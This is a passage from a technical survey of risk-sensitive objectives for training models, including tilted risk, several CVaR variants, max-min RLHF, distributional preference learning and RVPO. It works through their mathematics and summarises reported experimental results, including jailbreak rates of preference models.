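CVaR at α = 0.1 multiplies an outcome's weight by at most ten, but the tilt has no such cap. In S, the loss of 41 has 1% of the weight under the mean, 10% under CVaR at α = 0.1, and about 38% under the tilted risk at t = 0.1. The difference is larger still for very rare failures. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability one in a million and an answer with loss 0 otherwise. Under the tilted risk at t = 1, a harmful answer with a loss of 7 gets about 0.1% of the weight, and one with a loss of 14 gets about 55%. CVaR at α = 0.1 would give either one 0.001%.

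This calculation uses the exact distribution, but a training batch will almost never contain a one-in-a-million answer, so the tilt is less suited to rare catastrophes than the calculation suggests. Because the tilt doesn't cap the weight on an answer, a single wrong score can also dominate the gradient.

The tilt has no threshold either, so every example keeps some influence. The previous section described a model whose loss is 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise. As p falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its CVaR at α = 0.5 stays at 10, but its tilted risk at t = 0.1 falls from 9.35 to 7.09, so the training objective would reflect the improvement.

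The effect of a given t depends on the scale of the losses. Doubling every loss in Q raises its tilted risk at t = 0.5 from 2.25 to 7.47, because $\rho_t(2L)=2\rho_{2t}(L)$. Positive homogeneity would require 4.50. The tilted risk also fails subadditivity, since a doubled loss is the sum of two identical losses and its risk exceeds the sum of theirs. The tilted risk is therefore not coherent, although it satisfies monotonicity and the translation condition. A developer who converts losses from minutes to seconds has to divide t by 60 to keep the same preferences, whereas α needs no adjustment. The same applies when switching between two reward models that agree on every ranking but use different scales.

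The tilted risk can also be infinite when the mean and the CVaR are finite. If losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 3.30, but the tilted risk is infinite for every t of 1 or more. A finite sample always gives a finite estimate, so the estimate would not directly show that the true risk is infinite.

### Exponential utility in risk-sensitive control

The formula is much older than its use in machine learning. Ronald Howard and James Matheson used it in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) for problems in which each action affects the situations and costs that follow. They started from exponential utility, a rule for comparing gambles. Under this rule, a decision-maker facing a random cost C minimises the average of $e^{tC}$ for some positive t. The certain cost c that is exactly as bad as the gamble satisfies $e^{tc}=\mathbb{E}[e^{tC}]$,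 so

$$c=\frac{1}{t}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{tC}]=\rho_t(C).$$

Economists call c the certainty equivalent. Someone with t = 0.5 would accept a certain loss of up to 2.25 to avoid a random draw from the losses in Q, even though the average loss is 0.8.

Exponential utility is convenient because a sure cost doesn't change how a decision-maker ranks the remaining gambles. The tilted risk of a sum of independent costs also equals the sum of their tilted risks. These properties let a planner work backwards through a sequence of decisions, one step at a time, and still obtain the risk of the total cost.

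Other fields used the same function for different purposes. Kort and Bertsekas used it in 1972 as a smooth approximation to a maximum, and statisticians use exponential tilting to simulate rare events. Li and colleagues cite both uses and argue that machine learning had made little use of the function beyond robust regression and sequential decisions.

### Fairness and rare classes

In their experiments with positive t, Li and colleagues mostly tilted over groups of examples. Group g has $n_g$ of the n examples and an average loss $\bar\ell_g$, and the objective becomes

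$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}\,e^{t\bar\ell_g}\Big).$$

Suppose a common class has 20 times as many examples as a rare one, and the rare class has an average loss 0.1 higher. The rare class gets about 5% of the weight under the mean and about 88% at t = 50.

The 2023 paper reports results for three such tests. In the first, 23 sensors jointly trained a vehicle classifier without pooling their data (federated learning), with the tilt applied across sensors. In the second, a model learned a starting point from which it could adapt quickly to new sine-wave regression tasks, with the tilt applied across 5,000 training tasks. The third used HIV-1, a two-class dataset, after the researchers reduced the rare class to one example for every 20 of the common class.

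| Test | Measure | Mean objective | Tilted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, t = 0.1 | Average accuracy | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| | Accuracy on worst 10% of sensors | 0.421 | 0.707 |
| Sine-wave tasks, t = 2 | Average error | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| | Error on worst 10% of tasks | 5.16 | 4.29 |
| | Largest error | 19.1 | 13.59 |
| HIV-1 at 1:20, t = 50 | Overall accuracy | 0.888 | 0.921 |
| | Accuracy on rare class | 0.503 | 0.836 |

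Tilting greatly improved the worst cases, and the average on the test data did not get worse. On the sine-wave tasks, it even beat a method that trains directly on the worst task. That method had a largest error of 14.31 and an average error of 1.25. Li and colleagues attribute its weaker result to the difficulty of solving a worst-case problem over 5,000 tasks.

Other methods achieved much of the same improvement. On the sensors, q-FFL, an earlier objective designed for federated learning, reached 0.704 on the worst tenth, which is only two or three of the 23 devices. On the rare class in HIV-1, focal loss, which increases the weight on hard examples, reached 0.806, and CVaR reached 0.621. The CVaR result is not directly comparable with the exponential tilt's, because the tilt used the class labels to form groups, while CVaR as the paper defines it works on individual examples.

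A simpler remedy, lowering the decision threshold of an ordinarily trained classifier, also did nearly as well on the original HIV-1 data, where the imbalance is 1:4. Tilted training with t = 50 gave test accuracies of 0.917 on the rare class and 0.925 on the common one, while lowering the threshold to 0.26 gave 0.916 and 0.917. Most of the benefit there came from trading accuracy on one class for accuracy on the other, which doesn't require a new training objective.

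The best tilt, t, varied widely between tasks. Li and colleagues used t = 100 to separate handwritten 4s from 9s in imbalanced data. When compressing credit records, they used t = 200 to nearly equalise the losses of more and less educated borrowers, while t = 10 left part of the gap. They chose t on validation data in most experiments. The range from 0.1 to 200 suggests that a value chosen for one problem is unlikely to suit another.

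### Generalisation to new data

A low tilted risk on the training data helps only if the risk is also low on new examples. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) prove generalization bounds for tilted risk in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, but their main results are for negative t, which gives large losses less weight.

They assume non-negative losses with no upper limit, for which the average of $\ell^{1+\varepsilon}$ is finite for some ε between 0 and 1. For a finite set of candidate models, the gap between the tilted training loss and the ordinary mean loss on new data then shrinks in proportion to

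$$n^{-\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)} .$$

A hundred times as much data cuts the bound by a factor of about 10 when ε = 1 and about 4.6 when ε = 0.5, which allows the losses to have a heavier tail.

A negative t makes the proof possible because $e^{t\ell}$ then lies between 0 and 1 however large the loss is, so no single example can change the average much. The tilt also understates the mean, and this bias grows with the size of t. To get the stated rate, Aminian and colleagues let t approach zero in proportion to $n^{-1/(1+\varepsilon)}$. With ε = 1 and 10,000 examples, t is on the order of −0.01, which is close to ordinary averaging.

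These results give little support to training on the worst cases, because they concern the tilt as a stable way to estimate the mean and do not show that a small tail in training implies a small tail later. With positive t, the exponential of an unbounded loss can have an infinite average, as in the earlier example. Aminian and colleagues give separate bounds for bounded losses and note that an earlier result by Lee and co-authors on entropic risk also requires bounded losses.

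### Risk-seeking training for reasoning

Some recent work on language models uses the exponential to favour the best outcomes. The setting is mathematics, where a program can check each answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. Users may sample several answers and look for a correct one, which is why *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) argues that average reward is the wrong target. The usual alternative is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p,

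$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k .$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@32 of 27.5%. If 1% of its answers were harmful instead, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 32 attempts would also be 27.5%. Rare outputs can therefore be useful in mathematics, but safety training tries to remove them when they are harmful.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, apply the exponential to the sampled answers for each prompt and then take a plain average over prompts. They credit the form to Howard and Matheson. Treating the loss as the negative of the reward r, the objective for one prompt is to maximise

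$$-\frac{1}{t}\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-t\,r(y)}\big].$$

Positive t gives a risk-averse policy, and t → ∞ leaves only the lowest reward. Jiang and colleagues use negative t, for which the objective lies between the mean and the highest reward. (They write the parameter with the opposite sign, so their preferred value of 2 is t = −2 here.) The only change to the training algorithm is the advantage, which becomes

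$$A(y)=\frac{1}{t}\Big(1-\frac{e^{-t\,r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{-t\,r}]}\Big)$$

and reduces to the reward minus its average as t → 0. For four sampled answers, the formula gives these values:

| Correct answers | t | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Sum of absolute advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| 1 of 4 | −2 | 0.92 | −0.31 | 1.84 |
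| 1 of 4 | 2 | 0.41 | −0.14 | 0.83 |
| 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1.50 |
| 3 of 4 | −2 | 0.14 | −0.41 | 0.83 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 0.31 | −0.92 | 1.84 |

Risk-seeking training gives more weight to prompts where the model rarely answers correctly, and risk-averse training to prompts where it rarely fails.

Jiang and colleagues argue that ordinary training gets stuck on answers the model already favours. They tested this on a toy problem with 100 actions, starting from a policy concentrated on an action with a reward of 0.6 when the best action had a reward of 1. Ordinary training and weak tilts stayed at 0.6, while tilts of −4 or stronger reached 1. They also prove that one step of ordinary policy gradient can reduce the probability of the best action, while a strong enough tilt always increases it. Beyond a certain strength, further tilting makes the increase smaller.

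The result has a counterpart for bad answers, where an ordinary gradient step on the mean loss can at first make the worst answer more likely. Suppose a policy gives a harmless answer with probability 29%, a bad answer with a loss of 0.6 with probability 70%, and a very bad answer with a loss of 1 with probability 1%. Each answer has one parameter, and a softmax turns the parameters into probabilities. An ordinary step of size 1 lowers the common bad answer's parameter by 0.119 but the very bad answer's by only 0.006, because the update is proportional to an answer's current probability. After the softmax normalizes the probabilities, the very bad answer's probability rises from 1.00% to 1.04%. A step on the tilted objective with t = 8 instead lowers it from 1.00% to 0.96%. Further ordinary steps would eventually remove the very bad answer too.

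In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained five language models and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32, in per cent, for the runs on three of them.

| Model and training set | Before training | GRPO | Risk-seeking GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, deepmath103k | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, deepmath103k | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
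| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dapo17k | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math12k | 4.9 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, math12k | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

Pass@32 rose by 1.6 to 5 points over ordinary GRPO, and pass@1 stayed level or improved. Five of the six benchmarks have 30 or 40 problems, so reliably solving one more problem raises the average by about half a point. The gains are consistent across models, but each one comes from a small number of problems.

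For several models, pass@k was lower after ordinary GRPO than before training when k exceeded 256, which suggests that GRPO had concentrated probability on solutions the model could already produce. The risk-seeking version avoided this drop for some models but not for Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the MATH500 benchmark, Llama's pass@32 was 89.6% before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after risk-seeking GRPO.

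*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) instead uses pass@k directly as the reward, and reports steady gains in pass@k with no loss in pass@1. When Jiang and colleagues ran that method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with deepmath103k, it scored higher than their own method on pass@32 (49.8% against 48.3%) but lower on pass@1 (26.3% against 28.6%). A group reward of this kind can also credit wrong answers that appear alongside a correct one, a problem *RSPO* (2025) aims to fix. The exponential advantage avoids this problem because it is always negative for a wrong answer in a group that contains a correct one.

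The risk-seeking models also made new mistakes. Jiang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on each problem after GRPO and after risk-seeking training. About 8% of problems went from never solved under GRPO to solved in up to 40% of samples under risk-seeking training, and 3% went the other way. But another 3% went from always solved to sometimes failed, while only 1% went from sometimes failed to always solved. This might happen because, when three of four answers are correct, t = −2 reduces the size of the wrong answer's negative advantage from 0.75 to 0.41, as the table of advantages shows.

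## Whether the tail is taken over inputs, users or sampled outputs

Jiang and colleagues apply their exponential within each prompt. Averaging over the answers to each prompt first, then applying the exponential across prompts, would reward different behaviour. CVaR involves the same choice, and researchers use the name for several versions, two of which can differ by a factor of ten on the same model at α = 0.1.

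### Four objectives called CVaR

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$, $\pi(y\mid x)$ the probability that the policy answers $x$ with $y$, and $\ell(x,y)$ the loss. The superscript on each CVaR shows what the tail is taken over.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Joint CVaR:}\quad & \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\,x,y}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]\\
\text{Prompt CVaR:}\quad & \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\,x}\big[\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\,\ell(x,y)\big]\\
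\text{Response CVaR:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\,y\mid x}[\ell(x,y)]\big]\\
\text{User CVaR:}\quad & \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\,u}\big[\mathbb{E}_{x,y\mid u}\,\ell_u(x,y)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Joint CVaR pools all prompt–response pairs and averages the loss over the worst α fraction of them. Prompt CVaR averages the loss over the responses to each prompt, then averages these means over the worst α fraction of prompts. Response CVaR averages the loss over the worst α fraction of responses to each prompt, then averages the results over all prompts. User CVaR averages the losses of each user u, then averages these means over the worst-off α fraction of users. The loss in user CVaR is indexed by u because two users can judge the same answer differently.

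Joint CVaR is never smaller than prompt CVaR or response CVaR. In the dual form, it is the largest value of $\sum w(x,y)\,\ell(x,y)$ over weights that add up to 1 and satisfy

$$0\le w(x,y)\le\frac{p(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)}{\alpha}.$$

Prompt CVaR reweights the prompts, with $v(x)\le p(x)/\alpha$, but keeps the policy's response probabilities, so each pair has weight $v(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$. Response CVaR keeps the prompt probabilities but reweights the responses to each prompt, with $q(y\mid x)\le\pi(y\mid x)/\alpha$, so each pair has weight $p(x)\,q(y\mid x)$. Both kinds of weights are within the joint cap. Joint CVaR takes its maximum over a set that includes them all, so it can't be smaller than either prompt CVaR or response CVaR. For rewards the inequality reverses, and joint CVaR is the lowest of the three.

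When losses are never negative, joint CVaR is at most 1/α times either prompt CVaR or response CVaR. The cap limits joint CVaR to 1/α times the mean loss, and neither of the other two can fall below the mean.

### Two models that fail equally often

Suppose a failure has a loss of 1 and any other answer a loss of 0. Model A always fails on 10% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Model B fails 10% of the time on every prompt. At α = 0.1, the objectives give these values, with two partial improvements added for comparison:

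| Model | Mean | Joint CVaR | Prompt CVaR | Response CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| A, after failures on its bad prompts fall from 100% to 20% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B, after half its prompts stop failing | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

In both models, a tenth of prompt–response pairs are failures, so joint CVaR is 1 for each. Prompt CVaR is 1 for A, because its failures all fall on the same tenth of prompts, but 0.1 for B, since every prompt has an average loss of 0.1. Response CVaR is higher for B, because the worst tenth of responses to any prompt are all failures, whereas in A this is true of only one prompt in ten.

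The last two rows show which improvements each objective misses in training. On a prompt with failure rate f, the CVaR of the responses is f/α, up to a maximum of 1. Cutting the failure rate on A's bad prompts from 100% to 20% therefore removes four fifths of A's failures but leaves response CVaR unchanged. Training on response CVaR alone would favor taking an equally common prompt from a 5% failure rate to zero. Prompt CVaR reflects the improvement to A, but it doesn't change when half of B's prompts are repaired, because the worst tenth is as bad as before. Joint CVaR reflects both improvements, but with pass/fail losses it ranks models exactly as the mean does until it reaches its maximum of 1.

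Prompt CVaR suits harm that recurs with one kind of request. If A always gives the wrong dose for one group of drugs, a patient who asks again gets the same wrong dose. With B, asking three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 2.8%.

Response CVaR suits harm from people who can repeat a request. Someone who sends B the same harmful request 32 times has a 97% chance of at least one failure, whichever request it is, while A never fails on 90% of requests. An attacker who can also choose among requests will be able to make either model fail. Joint CVaR suits harm that a developer counts by the incident, such as leaks of private data, where it doesn't matter whether the incidents come from one prompt or many.

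Greedy decoding removes the output tail because it gives each prompt a single response. Response CVaR then equals the mean, and joint CVaR equals prompt CVaR. A still fails on a tenth of its prompts, but B would look perfect if its most likely response to each prompt were good. In tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B behaved somewhat like B, as it looked safe under greedy decoding but failed on most requests after repeated sampling.

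Random sampling doesn't separate A from B either if the developer draws only one response per prompt, since each model would fail on about 100 of 1,000 prompts. With two responses per prompt, A would fail both times on about 100 prompts and never just once, while B would fail both times on about 10 prompts and once on about 180.

### Two accounts of risk-averse RLHF

Published descriptions of a single method differ on what the tail is taken over. Chaudhary and colleagues define their objective as the average return over the worst α fraction of episodes, which is joint CVaR because an episode is a prompt from the dataset together with the policy's response. At each step they generate a response to each prompt in a mixed batch and, after a warm-up period, train only on the episodes with the lowest returns.

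Their test uses a different tail. On the film review completion task, they report the average sentiment of the completed text over prompts that themselves score −2.5 or lower. The prompt's score determines this tail before the model writes anything, so the tail consists of the prompts that look worst, which aren't necessarily the ones the model handles worst. By the dual form, the average loss on a fixed tenth of prompts can't exceed prompt CVaR at α = 0.1, but can be far below it. The test would leave out a prompt that looks harmless but reliably leads the model to write something vicious.

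Liu and colleagues restate that earlier work's objective as response CVaR, the average over prompts of the CVaR of each prompt's responses. Their own method follows this definition. For each prompt, it samples several responses and predicts a separate threshold. For model A, the two descriptions of the earlier method give losses of 1 and 0.1.

Response CVaR has an advantage when the scores come from a reward model fitted to comparisons. The Bradley–Terry fit leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt (see the first section). Adding a constant c(x) to all rewards for prompt x raises response CVaR by the average of c(x), which is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Under joint or prompt CVaR, the constants can determine which prompts enter the tail. If a reward model scores every poem between 2 and 4 and every medical answer between −4 and −2, the worst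 half of an evenly mixed batch will be entirely medical, even if the medical answers are excellent. Chaudhary and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their sentiment and toxicity classifiers score all texts on a common scale.

### The worst-off users

With users in place of prompts, A always fails a tenth of its users and B fails every user a tenth of the time. User CVaR is 1 for A and 0.1 for B, whereas averaging each user's CVaR gives 0.1 for A and 1 for B. The same proof applies, since the joint CVaR over users, prompts and responses is at least as large as user CVaR.

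User CVaR and prompt CVaR can still differ for the same model. Suppose that 1,000 people each send ten prompts and that a tenth of all prompts always fail. If each person sends one failing prompt, prompt CVaR is 1 but user CVaR is 0.1. If 100 people send all the failing prompts, perhaps because they write in a language the model handles badly, both are 1. User CVaR is therefore suited to measuring harm that accumulates on the same people.

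Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train for the worst-off group of users. With a separate reward $r_u$ for each group, their objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term equals the reward form of user CVaR when α is no larger than the smallest group's share, because the worst-off group can then fill the whole tail. The two can differ when a group's share is smaller than α, because CVaR caps that group's weight and max-min doesn't.

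The data rarely show which group a user belongs to, so Chakraborty and colleagues infer it. They start with several reward models and assign each user to the model that best explains that user's choices. Then they refit each model on the users assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing. At each step of policy training, they find the group with the lowest expected reward and update the policy to raise that group's reward.

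An initial test of max-min training used GPT-2 on film reviews. Of the simulated users, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short. These preferences are compatible, so the test doesn't show what happens when satisfying one group means failing the other.

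A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with GPT-4 simulating the users. As one group came to outnumber the other in the data, a single reward model's accuracy in predicting the minority's choices fell from 70.4% with equal groups to 48.8% at 2:1 and 42.0% at 10:1, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 then compared answers from policies trained for three pairs of groups with the base model's answers. The table gives the win rates in per cent. In each pair, the group that becomes the minority is listed second.

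| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Max-min training scored 10 to 15 points higher for the minority than training on a single reward learned from a 10:1 split of users, and it didn't lower the majority's score. But the max-min reward models learned from evenly split users, so the single reward learned from a 1:1 split is the closer comparison. Against that baseline, the second group gained 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points. The test had only 50 instructions, so each instruction is worth about two points. Most of the advantage over the 10:1 policy may therefore come from the balanced data.

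Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far a policy trained on a single reward falls short of a group's own best policy. The bound rises with how distinctive the group's preferences are and is proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the data. Shrinking a group from 20% of the data to 1% raises this factor only from 0.80 to 0.99.

### What comparisons reveal about users

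More fundamentally, preference comparisons may not show which users are worst off. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, only affine combinations of users' rewards (weighted sums plus a constant) give the same ranking of responses for every set of rewards that fits the preference data. This rules out both max-min and CVaR over users for any α below 1.

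The reason is again a free constant, this time one for each user. Suppose experts and beginners judge two answers as follows:

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4 | 1 |
| Beginners | 2 | 3 |
| Lower of the two | 2 | 1 |
| Experts, after adding 10 | 14 | 11 |
| Lower of the two, after adding 10 | 2 | 3 |

Max-min picks the first answer before the change and the second after it, even though the experts' choices and the beginners' choices would each stay the same. The average picks the first answer both times. The max-min algorithm can have this problem because it compares the groups' learned rewards directly.

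One way around it is to measure each group's reward from a common starting point, such as its average reward under the reference policy, so that the constants cancel. The objective is then to raise the reward of the group that has gained least from training, which may not be the group that was worst off at the start. The proof doesn't exclude this approach, because it covers only rules that combine the users' rewards for one response at a time. The win rates against the base model in the Tulu2 test are also relative measures.

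Even the average reward can't be learned if the data don't record who made each comparison. To prove this, Shirali and colleagues take any population, make its preferences γ times as strong, and add indifferent users until the original members are only a fraction 1/γ of the whole. The average reward of every response stays the same. As γ grows, nearly all the comparisons come from indifferent users, who choose at random, so the data look the same however the responses rank by average reward.

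In one of their examples, 90% of users slightly prefer the second of two answers, with a reward of 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. The other 10% find the second answer offensive, and their rewards are 0.5 and −10. The average reward is 0.5 for the first answer and −0.1 for the second, so training on the true average would protect the minority without any tail objective. But the second answer wins 56% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to anonymous data would rank it higher.

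They find that a little information about annotators helps. If each comparison comes with another from the same person, a developer can partly correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If every type of user judges every pair, there is a loss that recovers the right policy with enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss that recovers the right policy in this way can use the other pairs, so a developer who wants to use all the data has to train a separate reward model for each type.

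### A distribution of scores for each response

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. They prove that a reward model fitted to data that mixes hidden contexts ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that an annotator prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative. Each comparison counts equally, however strongly the annotator feels.

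One example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but students who need the grant to afford college lose a great deal. A tail objective applied afterwards to this reward model can't correct for their loss, because the model's scores no longer reflect it.

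Distributional preference learning keeps some of that information by fitting a distribution of scores to each response. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ that depend on the response. The model gives the probability that response a beats response b as

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Another version assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced scores. Either way, a wide distribution is a sign that people disagree about the response or judged it by different standards.

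Siththaranjan and colleagues then score each response by the 0.01-quantile of its reward distribution, which is the VaR at α = 0.01. Suppose a harmful but detailed answer has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and a refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 0.01-quantile is −3.65, lower than the refusal's −1.16. For a normal distribution, CVaR would give similar results, since it subtracts 2.67 standard deviations from the mean where VaR subtracts 2.33.

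This tail is taken over judgements of a single response, so different people can be in it for each response, whereas user CVaR keeps the same users in the tail for all responses. Suppose two equally large groups each object to a different half of a model's answers, and each objection counts as a loss of 1. User CVaR at α = 0.5 is then 0.5, but taking the worst half of judgements separately for each answer gives 1. The per-response version is stricter and suits cases where a single answer can harm whoever objects to it most. User CVaR lets good answers offset bad ones for the same user.

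The experiments used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A model trained on the combined data is not given the standard used for each comparison. The researchers measured the jailbreak rate, which is the share of jailbreak prompts for which a preference model scored a harmful response above a safe one. For ordinary prompts, they measured how often the model gave the higher score to the response that annotators had judged more helpful.

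| Preference model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 0.01-quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, 0.01-quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

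Using the quantile reduced the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% in the better version, without reducing helpfulness accuracy. Part of that drop makes up for starting at a higher rate than the standard model's 25.1%. Compared with the standard model, the jailbreak rate was about 12 points lower and accuracy was 2 points lower.

The distributions also showed the mixture of standards. In the normal version, differences between the responses' mean scores accounted for 89% of the variance on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. The rest of the variance was within individual responses' distributions.

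All these figures describe preference models. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) reuses the jailbreak test and the standard model, which it identifies as a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B. Siththaranjan and colleagues expected a chatbot trained on a preference model to share its preference for jailbroken responses, but they didn't train one. A policy in training could also find responses unlike any in the tested pairs.

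The fitted spread also depends on the formula's assumption that the scores of a and b are independent draws, even though the same annotator judges both. If some annotators are harsher overall, their harshness lowers both scores and cancels out of every comparison, so we can't measure it from the data.

### The weakest of several criteria

A single answer can also have several scores. In Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, the tail ranges over the criteria by which a judge marks one answer. Their starting point is GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each criterion separately across the group of answers sampled for a prompt, then averages the standardised scores $Z_1,\dots,Z_M$. RVPO replaces that average with

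$$-\frac{1}{k}\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-kZ_j}\Big).$$

This is the tilted risk with loss −Z and tilt k, negated to make it a reward, so it lies between the average and the lowest score. Suppose one answer has a standardised score of 0 on all four criteria and another has scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3. GDPO gives both an average of 0. RVPO also gives the first answer 0, but it gives the second −0.91 at k = 0.5 and −2.31 at k = 2.

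Taking the tail over criteria is useful when one failure can spoil an answer, such as when an otherwise sound treatment plan leaves out the warning to call an ambulance. It gives no extra weight to rare responses or neglected prompts, because training still averages over both.

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 20,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as passing or failing on 5 to 17 criteria. The researchers tested the models on the 5,000 questions of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every 50 steps during the 300-step training. The table gives averages over five training runs, first for the best checkpoint and then for the last.

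| Training reward | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167 / 0.072 | 0.196 / 0.160 | 0.242 / 0.143 |
| Average of criteria (GDPO) | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.207 / 0.042 |
| Lowest criterion only | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.243 / 0.157 |
| RVPO, k rising from 0.5 to 2 | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

RVPO's clearest advantage over averaging is at the end of training, when GDPO had lost most of its earlier gains at 7B and 14B. The evidence is weaker at the best checkpoints, where RVPO's 14B result of 0.254 is close to the 0.242 from a single overall score (the standard deviations across runs were 0.017 and 0.011, respectively). The researchers also chose the schedule for k by its results on the medical task at 7B, without a separate development set, though they used it unchanged at the other two sizes.

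In a single run with a 7B model, RVPO did better than GDPO on accuracy, completeness and awareness of context, but worse on communication and following instructions. On a tool-calling task with two rewards, one for correct calls and one for the required format, RVPO learned the format faster. Final accuracy was about the same: both methods reached 71.9% with the 1.5B model, while RVPO reached 80.4% and GDPO 80.7% with the 3B model.

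Like any tail objective, RVPO can give extra weight to bad scores that are only noise. To test this in the 3B medical runs, the labels of one weak criterion were replaced with coin flips. Training on the lowest criterion alone gave the corrupted criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, while RVPO's softer minimum limited this to 1.2 times.

The weights also don't reflect how serious each criterion is. RVPO gives a low score for tone as much weight as an equally low score for safety, unless the developer adds weights for importance after standardising. Standardising can even hide a serious failure. When every answer in the group fails a criterion, the scores for that criterion have no spread, so they can't favour one answer over another.

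## Estimating and training on the tail from samples

The formulas for CVaR and the tilted risk use the full distribution of losses, but each training step uses only a small batch. This causes little trouble for the mean, because a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. With a tail objective, few examples in a batch belong to the tail, and the batch's own tail has lower losses on average than the true tail.

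### Noise and bias in a small batch

In a batch of 100 with α = 0.05, only the five examples with the highest losses contribute gradients. If a single example's gradient has variance s², averaging 100 gradients gives a variance of s²/100, while averaging five gives s²/5. The CVaR gradient therefore has 1/α = 20 times the variance, and reducing it to s²/100 would take a batch of 2,000 examples. This assumes that gradients vary as much inside the tail as outside it. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove an upper bound on the variance with the same scaling, proportional to 1/(αB) for a batch of size B.

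Batches of two examples are enough to show the bias. Suppose half of a model's answers have a loss of 1 and the other half a loss of 0, so the CVaR at α = 0.5 is 1. The CVaR of a two-example batch is the larger of its two losses, which is 0 in the quarter of batches where both losses are 0 and 1 in the rest. The average batch CVaR is therefore 0.75 rather than 1.

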